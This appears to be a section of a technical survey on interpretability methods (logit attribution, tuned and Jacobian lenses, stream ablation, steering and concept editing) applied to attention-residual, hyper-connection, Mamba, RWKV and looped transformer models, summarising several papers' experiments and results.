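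Implementations also differ in what they treat as a source. *Depth Memory* and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) both describe the sources as separate layer outputs. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, describe them as cumulative states, each of which contains all earlier outputs. Suppose each state is a plain running sum, and the readout gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the embedding, the state after layer one and the state after layer two. The embedding has the smallest weight, but its total multiplier is 1 because it is part of all three. Layer one's output has a multiplier of 0.8, and layer two's output has a multiplier of 0.5.

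Luo and colleagues wrote their version from the published description because the original code was unavailable. In their 28-layer model, neighbouring states were so similar that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers. At about one billion parameters, their version had a perplexity of 31.76, worse than the 29.70 of a standard transformer, whereas Chen, Zhang and colleagues report a consistent improvement across model sizes. The two versions probably differ in ways that matter, so results about the weights in one may not hold for the other.

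Some newer designs keep the plain residual sum. Luo and colleagues propose adding a weighted mixture of earlier outputs to each layer's input, but the layer's output still goes into an ordinary residual stream. *Depth Memory* proposes a separate memory alongside such a stream. If the readout uses only the residual stream, direct logit attribution applies to these models without multipliers. Both papers report that their designs had lower perplexity than standard transformers and attention residuals in their own tests, so a model may be able to benefit from choosing between earlier layers while keeping the plain sum.

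### Removing and restoring streams

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained what they describe as the first open mHC language model, with 781 million parameters and four streams. They argue that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and so "do not directly transfer" to several. This is too strong for direct logit attribution, which still works if each layer's output is multiplied by its mᵢ. Applying the output matrix to only one stream, or to a layer's output without its multiplier, would give the wrong attribution.

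They asked whether similar streams also have the same function, and did not test direct logit attribution or the logit lens. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which compares how two streams arrange the same set of inputs. In the middle layers, the four streams formed two groups of similar streams, and the difference between the groups shrank towards the final layer.

They then tested the streams by removing and restoring them:

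1. Run the model normally, and save the state of each stream and all mixing matrices.
2. Run it again with the saved matrices, set two streams to zero at one layer, and measure how far the predictions move, using the KL divergence.
3. Restore one of the two streams from the saved run and measure again.

The recovery is the share of the damage that the restored stream undoes:

recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream restored) / (divergence with both at zero)

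If the divergence is 2 when both streams are set to zero and 0.5 when one is restored, the recovery is 75%. The next table gives the recovery for every pair, averaged over layers.

| Pair of streams | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
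| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

Streams 1 and 3 had similar representations, but restoring stream 3 undid almost 16 percentage points more of the damage than restoring stream 1, so similar streams are not always interchangeable. Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 recovered most of the loss, which Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy.

High recovery from restoring either stream alone doesn't necessarily mean that one stream can replace the other. For small disturbances, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams hold identical copies of a signal and later layers add them, restoring one halves the missing signal and cuts the divergence to a quarter, a recovery of 75%. Two unrelated signals of equal effect would give about 50% each. The figures for streams 0 and 2 are close to what two added copies would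 produce without the model compensating for the missing half. This comparison is only rough, though, because setting whole streams to zero is a large disturbance.

Saving the mixing matrices keeps the experiment close to the fixed-matrix decomposition, but it leaves out any damage or compensation that new mixing would cause. Averaging over layers also assumes that a stream keeps its role from one layer to the next, but the stream with the same number may have a different role in another layer. The model was weak, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured changes in the whole distribution of predictions rather than in correct answers.

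The size of the C weights grew with depth, while A and B stayed stable. Attribution without C would therefore tend to understate the credit due to later layers relative to earlier ones in this model.

### Routing weights and their effects

Unlike an ordinary transformer, one with attention residuals has weights that seem to show how much each layer takes from each earlier one. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether these weights indicate which sources matter.

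He compared two models with 0.6 billion parameters. One learned its weights in training, using the block version from the public codebase *Open Attention Residuals*. The other was a standard transformer that he loaded into the same code. For the standard model, the code sets every query to zero and gives the current group a fixed bonus of 3, so the weight on the current group is

e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

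where S is the number of sources. This is about 0.95 with two sources and 0.74 with eight, whatever the text. The measured average was 0.840, exactly as the formula predicts. These weights contain no information about what the standard model learned. The conversion also changes the model's outputs, so the comparison does not show how the original transformer works.

Javadov tested both models on 200 synthetic prompts. For each prompt, the model had to give the value of one key from a list of key-value pairs, with four possible answers. Javadov sorted the sources into the embedding, the latest completed group, older completed groups, and the current group. To test a source, he set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. In the standard model, removing the current group lowered the log-probability by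 8.24, while removing any other source lowered it by at most 0.02.

In the trained model, weight and effect often disagreed.

| Source | Weight in attention layers | Drop | Weight in MLP layers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Latest completed group | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older completed groups | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Current group | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

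MLP layers weighted the current group more than twice as heavily as the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current group. Almost all of that damage came from the first third of the layers. The older groups mattered mainly to attention layers in the last third.

Part of the mismatch may come from how Javadov measured the two quantities. The weights are averages over all layers at the final token, only for prompts that the model answered correctly, while the drops cover all 200 prompts. An average weight of 0.228 could be consistent with a much larger weight in the early MLPs where the embedding matters. Early layers also have few sources available, so without the embedding they may have no other good source of the token's identity.

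A source's weight also does not measure its credit, because it leaves out the source's length and direction. The weights in the table determine what layers take as input, not what reaches the readout. The study is therefore good evidence against ranking sources by weight, but it does not test the formula α_out × (w · vᵢ).

Javadov points out that rescaling tests whether the model relies on a route, not whether the source contains useful information, because other sources may supply the same information. He studied one trained model on one artificial task, and the model answered only 54% of the prompts correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The code comes from the same developer as *Delta Attention Residuals*, which describes a version that attends to cumulative states. If the trained model does too, its weight on the embedding understates how much of the embedding each layer receives.

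### Credits, effects and derivatives

These designs favour the view that additive attribution depends on skip connections. The weighted sums are exact, and credits stay the same when the streams are renumbered, because an additive route still joins each layer to the readout. However, the credits require an extra assumption, since they treat multipliers that the model computed from its state as constants. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Javadov compared such credits with the effect of removing a layer. Several of the released models have public weights, so researchers could record the multipliers and make that comparison.

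When a component is removed from any transformer, the remaining attention heads and MLPs can compensate. In these models, the mixing or routing weights can change as well, and those who doubt that additive terms are causal contributions can point to this additional response. The example with the swapped streams shows that a change in these weights alone can reverse the sign of an effect. How often this happens in trained models is unknown, because Peng and colleagues froze the mixing and Javadov changed the weights himself.

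Derivatives account for how the weights depend on the input instead of treating the weights as constants. A derivative taken at the actual state would still miss an abrupt change such as the swap. For hyper-connections, a Jacobian lens would need one matrix for each stream. An average of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the contribution of the mixing would not cancel out when averaged over prompts, just as the identity does not in an ordinary residual network.

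With attention residuals, whether a Jacobian lens is useful depends on which state it reads. The input aₗ affects the output only through layer l, so, as in a plain network, the derivative with respect to aₗ has no identity term. The derivative with respect to a stored output vᵢ covers every later layer that uses it. If the readout mixes the sources, this derivative also includes a direct term whose weight α_out is always positive. The lens should therefore read the stored outputs rather than the layer inputs.

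## Recurrent language models, which also carry information in a state

Mamba and RWKV are language models that don't use attention. Like transformers, they have a residual stream that runs across layers. Each layer also carries a recurrent state along the sequence, updating it at every token by multiplication and addition. These models are a mixed case because an additive decomposition over layers covers the residual stream but not the recurrent state.

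### What the sum over layers covers

In a Mamba layer, let hₜ be the residual stream at token t, uₜ the input that the layer computes from it, and sₜ the recurrent state. Leaving out some details, the layer computes

- state update: sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ
- output: yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜuₜ
- addition to the residual stream: h′ₜ = hₜ + P(gₜ ⊙ yₜ)

Aₜ makes the old state decay, Bₜ sets what the layer writes into the state, and Cₜ sets what it reads out. Dₜ passes the input straight to the output, the gate gₜ scales each entry, and the matrix P converts the result to the coordinates of the residual stream. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the decay, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest.

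An additive decomposition over layers uses only the third line. It has one term for the embedding and one for each layer's P(gₜ ⊙ yₜ) at the last token. The sum is as exact as it is in a pre-norm transformer.

Suppose a one-layer model reads two tokens with values 8 and 2. At each token, the layer halves the old state, adds the token's value and outputs the new state. The state is 8 after the first token and 4 + 2 = 6 after the second. The layer adds 6 to the residual stream, which already holds the second token's 2, so the logit is 8. The decomposition assigns 2 to the embedding and 6 to the layer. With the decay held fixed, the layer's 6 splits into 4 from the first token and 2 from the second, much as READ divided a video model's scan among patches. But if a change at the second token raised the decay factor from 0.5 to 1, the layer would output 10, which the decomposition with fixed decay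 would not predict.

In a deeper model, what an early layer adds at the first token can reach the second token only through a later layer, so it counts towards the later layer's term. The same happens in a transformer when an attention head brings in information from an earlier position. But a transformer stores earlier positions separately, while a recurrent state merges them into a memory of fixed size.

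RWKV alternates time-mixing modules, which update a recurrent state, with channel-mixing modules, which work like MLPs. The pseudocode in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) computes the update to the residual stream and the new recurrent state as separate results. In the earlier versions that *Eagle and Finch* (2024) describes, the state is a matrix, a decaying sum of products of keys (which work like addresses) and values (the stored content). RWKV-7 can also delete content. *SANE* (2026) writes its update as

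Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(diag(wₜ) + zₜᵀbₜ) + vₜᵀkₜ

where diag(wₜ) is the decay, zₜᵀbₜ can remove what the state holds under one key, and vₜᵀkₜ writes a new value under a key. If a row of the state is (4, 3), the decay is negligible and the model removes nearly everything in the first entry, the row becomes roughly (0, 3) before the new write.

When a later layer in a residual stream erases an earlier layer's write, a decomposition gives the write and its erasure large credits of opposite sign. RWKV-7 instead erases an old write by multiplying it by almost zero, so unrolling the recurrent state gives that write almost no credit.

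Larger models now use these mechanisms too. According to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026), Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Each linear-attention layer holds a fixed-size recurrent state. Kimi K3 also uses attention residuals, so a complete decomposition of it would have to handle both these and the recurrent state.

### Tuned lenses and steering on Mamba and RWKV

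An interpretability method can transfer to recurrent models in three senses: it runs on them, it recovers content known to be in them, and changing the model along the directions it finds changes the output.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, argued that the tuned lens depends on only one feature of the transformer, its pre-norm residual blocks, which Mamba and RWKV share. They trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. They evaluated each lens by its perplexity, which is lower when the lens gives more probability to the actual next token. As in transformers, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

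The logit lens did about equally well on Mamba and RWKV-v4 in later layers, but much worse on Mamba in early layers. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix for its input embedding and its output. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the current token's row of that matrix. Multiplying it by the same matrix tends to give that token the highest score, so the lens returns the input token instead of a prediction. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on a Mamba model with separate matrices. If it is right, the poor early-layer results come from the shared matrix and not from the recurrence.

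The team also tried activation steering on Mamba 2.8B and on BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data. They averaged the difference in the residual stream between answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not, then added a multiple of this vector while the model ran. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model.

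Recurrent models also allow steering through the recurrent state. In one example, Paulo and colleagues computed a vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to the state of RWKV-v5 just before the response. The model then told its story about dogs in French. Steering the residual stream and the recurrent state together had a slightly larger effect than steering either one, but less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the recurrent state. Credit assigned to the residual stream and credit assigned to the recurrent state would overlap for the same reason, because the layers compute one from the other.

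They also fine-tuned models to answer wrongly when a prompt mentioned "Bob", then trained linear classifiers on the residual stream for prompts that mentioned "Alice" instead. The best classifiers still recovered the correct answer on hard "Bob" prompts, with an average score of 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM (0.5 is chance).

All three methods ran on recurrent models. The lenses and classifiers recovered known content, and steering changed the output. The study left out methods that analyse circuits, so it did not test direct logit attribution.

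### A Jacobian lens for the recurrent state

A lens on the residual stream can miss information that a recurrent state holds for later. Testing the model's answers does not show where the information is either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot show whether a recurrent model failed to store a fact or failed to read it back.

In September 2026, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens to recurrent states. Using 1,000 prompts, as in the original method, they fitted one lens to the residual stream at each layer and another to the recurrent state. This gives two readings in the coordinates of the final residual stream:

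- residual reading: r_h = J_h h
- state reading: r_s = J_s s

The usual readout then turns either reading into scores for words. Because their coordinates match, the readings can also be added. The joint reading is their sum after each is scaled to length 1, which keeps the longer one from dominating.

The study compared Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion) and two versions of Mamba-3 (1.5 billion) with the transformer Pythia 2.8B and with Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers. The six families of tasks were multi-step questions, translation, order of operations, poetry, word association and typo correction. Each involves a known intermediate concept. For example, to say what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, a model might first identify Seattle.

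The recovery score depends on the concept's best rank across all layers in the lens's list of words. A concept that ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside the top 100 scores 0. The score does not measure whether the model answers correctly.

The state lens scored higher than the residual Jacobian lens on five of the six families for Mamba-1, all six for Mamba-2, five for one version of Mamba-3 and four for the other. These counts use the better of two versions of the state lens for each family, which slightly favours the state. The next table gives the Mamba-2 scores using a single version of the state lens. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the recurrent state before adding the state reading to the residual reading.

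| Task | Logit lens | Residual Jacobian lens | State Jacobian lens | Joint | Joint, scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Translation | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
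| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

The state lens recovers concepts that the residual Jacobian lens misses. When the researchers scrambled the state and read it alone, it never scored above 0.164, so the result depends on how the state's values are arranged. The advantage also remained on all six families when they used only the middle half of Mamba-2's layers.

On four families, adding a scrambled state to the residual reading also beat the residual reading alone, so some of the joint reading's improvement does not depend on what the state contains. For poetry, a scrambled state produces most of the improvement.

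The residual Jacobian lens is also a weak baseline on Mamba-2, where the logit lens beats it on three families. On order of operations, the state lens scored 0.795 and the residual Jacobian lens 0.460, but a tuned lens on the residual stream reached 0.666. The gain from reading the recurrent state may therefore be closer to 0.13 than to 0.34. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on every family for Pythia, but on only one for Nemotron. Wang and Reid caution that these models differ in training and size as well as architecture, so the cause is unclear.

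### How long a concept stays readable

Part of the state lens's advantage may come from the state acting as memory. On the Space Needle prompt, Seattle showed up in both lenses at the end of "Needle". At layer 28, it stayed first in the state lens until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while Mamba-2 processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. A residual decomposition at one of the tokens in that phrase would show little sign of Seattle.

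Not all concepts follow this pattern. When a question required the model to work out that emerald is the birthstone for May, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 answered both questions correctly.

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared in a lens's top five at one or more layers. Towards the end of the list, the average count was 7.5 for Mamba-1's recurrent state, 6.7 for Mamba-2's, and 2.1 for Pythia's residual stream. Mamba-1's count rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when the researchers read all 63 available layers instead of a few, so these counts are not estimates of memory size.

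### Edits that change the report but not the answer

Wang and Reid tested whether the lens's directions causally affect the models' output by editing the models along them. In one test, the edit replaced Canada with Brazil when a model was about to complete "Name a country" with "Canada". The edit succeeded if "Brazil" entered the model's top five predictions. A harder test required the model to use the new concept. For example, if the edit replaced Einstein with Newton while the model was answering a question about the scientist's first name, the model had to answer "Isaac".

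They compared two kinds of edit. Coordinate exchange swaps how far the state extends along the two concepts' directions. If the state already points more towards the target than the source, the swap makes matters worse. The alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from the source towards the target:

x′ = x + |x · a| (b − a)

where x is the state, and a and b are the directions for the source and the target, scaled to length 1. The table shows results when the researchers edited the residual stream and the recurrent state together, or the residual stream alone in Pythia.

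| Model | Target reported, exchange | Target reported, guarded | New answer given, exchange | New answer given, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 6 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% | 15 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 61% | 75% | 5 of 90 | 2 of 90 |

After guarded edits, the models rarely used the target concept to answer the question. In 37 to 74 of the 90 trials, depending on the model, they output the concept itself, such as "Newton" instead of "Isaac". Limited ability explains some of the failures, since the Mamba models and Pythia had answered at most 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. It is a weaker explanation for Nemotron, which had answered 49 correctly.

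Directions in the recurrent state have a causal effect of their own. Guarded edits to Mamba-2's recurrent state alone brought the target into the top five in 258 of 335 trials, while random edits of the same size never did. On Mamba-3, editing only the recurrent state produced the new answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero. Edits to the two could therefore interfere, although reading the state and the residual stream together usually helped.

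In another experiment, Wang and Reid tested whether Mamba-2 depends on the directions that the state lens finds. At each token, they removed up to ten of these directions from the recurrent states in the middle half of the model's layers. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. The test therefore gave no sign that the model depends on these directions, even where the state lens recovers concepts best. The residual stream may supply the same information, or the model may use directions in the recurrent state that the lens misses.

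### Transformers that reuse their layers

Looped transformers are instead recurrent across depth, because they apply the same layers several times at each token. In an earlier paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs through its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, which applies a core of four layers 16 times between two opening and two closing layers. They treated each application of a layer as a separate layer, which gives 192 layers for Ouro and 68 for Huginn, and fitted Jacobian lenses as usual.

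A lens from each layer to the final state ran without errors, but on Ouro it returned only punctuation for the first three loops. The researchers then fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", these lenses showed "Italy" from the second loop on, yet the average derivative from the second loop to the third did not carry "Italy" across. Wang and Reid explain that Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop predict the next token directly, and that the next loop re-encodes this prediction nonlinearly.

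On Huginn, a lens worked no further back than about two repetitions before its target. When targets were spread over the depth of the network, the answer "Tokyo" was readable almost from the start. Lenses fitted to different repetitions were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), so one lens could be used for all of them.

How well the logit lens worked depended strongly on training. Its top word matched the model's final prediction for 60% to 92% of tokens at the ends of Ouro's loops, 15% to 25% in Huginn's repeated layers, and at most 9% in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. All three models have skip connections, so skip connections alone do not make intermediate states readable. Training the output matrix on states from several depths seems to help.

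Edits to Ouro worked more often when they covered all remaining loops. Replacing a concept in loops 2 to 4 gave the new answer in 38% of trials, but replacing it only in loop 2 did so in 21%, because later loops partly restored the original concept. Removing a single concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers intact, whereas removing ten directions left only six. Testing only single directions would therefore have suggested that the loop hardly matters. The same kind of compensation makes single ablations misleading in ordinary transformers.

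Neither study computed direct logit attribution. For Ouro, it would have to include a normalisation between loops, as in a post-norm model. For Huginn, it would have to include a learned matrix that combines the state with the embedded input at the start of each repetition.

### What each view can take from these results

Every method described here runs on recurrent models, which is the easiest test to pass. The lenses also recovered known content, although looped transformers needed lenses with nearer targets. Causal effects have carried over only in part, since edits can change which word a model reports but do not reliably change an answer that depends on the edited concept.

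The logit lens, the tuned lens and steering carried over to Mamba and RWKV, which both have an ordinary residual stream. This is consistent with the view that additive attribution depends on skip connections, but it is weak evidence that they are necessary, because every model tested had them. The sum over layers also leaves out any concept that a layer stores in its recurrent state for later, until the layer's output adds that concept to the residual stream.

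The gap between reading and use in Mamba-2 is a possible reason to doubt that additive terms are causal contributions, and hybrid models provide another. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that their linear-attention layers construct the query that full attention uses to retrieve information. Such a layer could be essential to an answer even if its own output added nothing directly to the answer's logit.

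The state lens gives derivative-based methods their strongest support, because it reads a memory whose size and coordinates differ from those of the residual stream. In the looped models, however, an average derivative can fail to carry a concept between two states that both contain it. Wang and Reid note that the lens cannot detect a concept that a model contains but is not using to produce its output. A low reading from a recurrent state is therefore poor evidence that the model has forgotten something.
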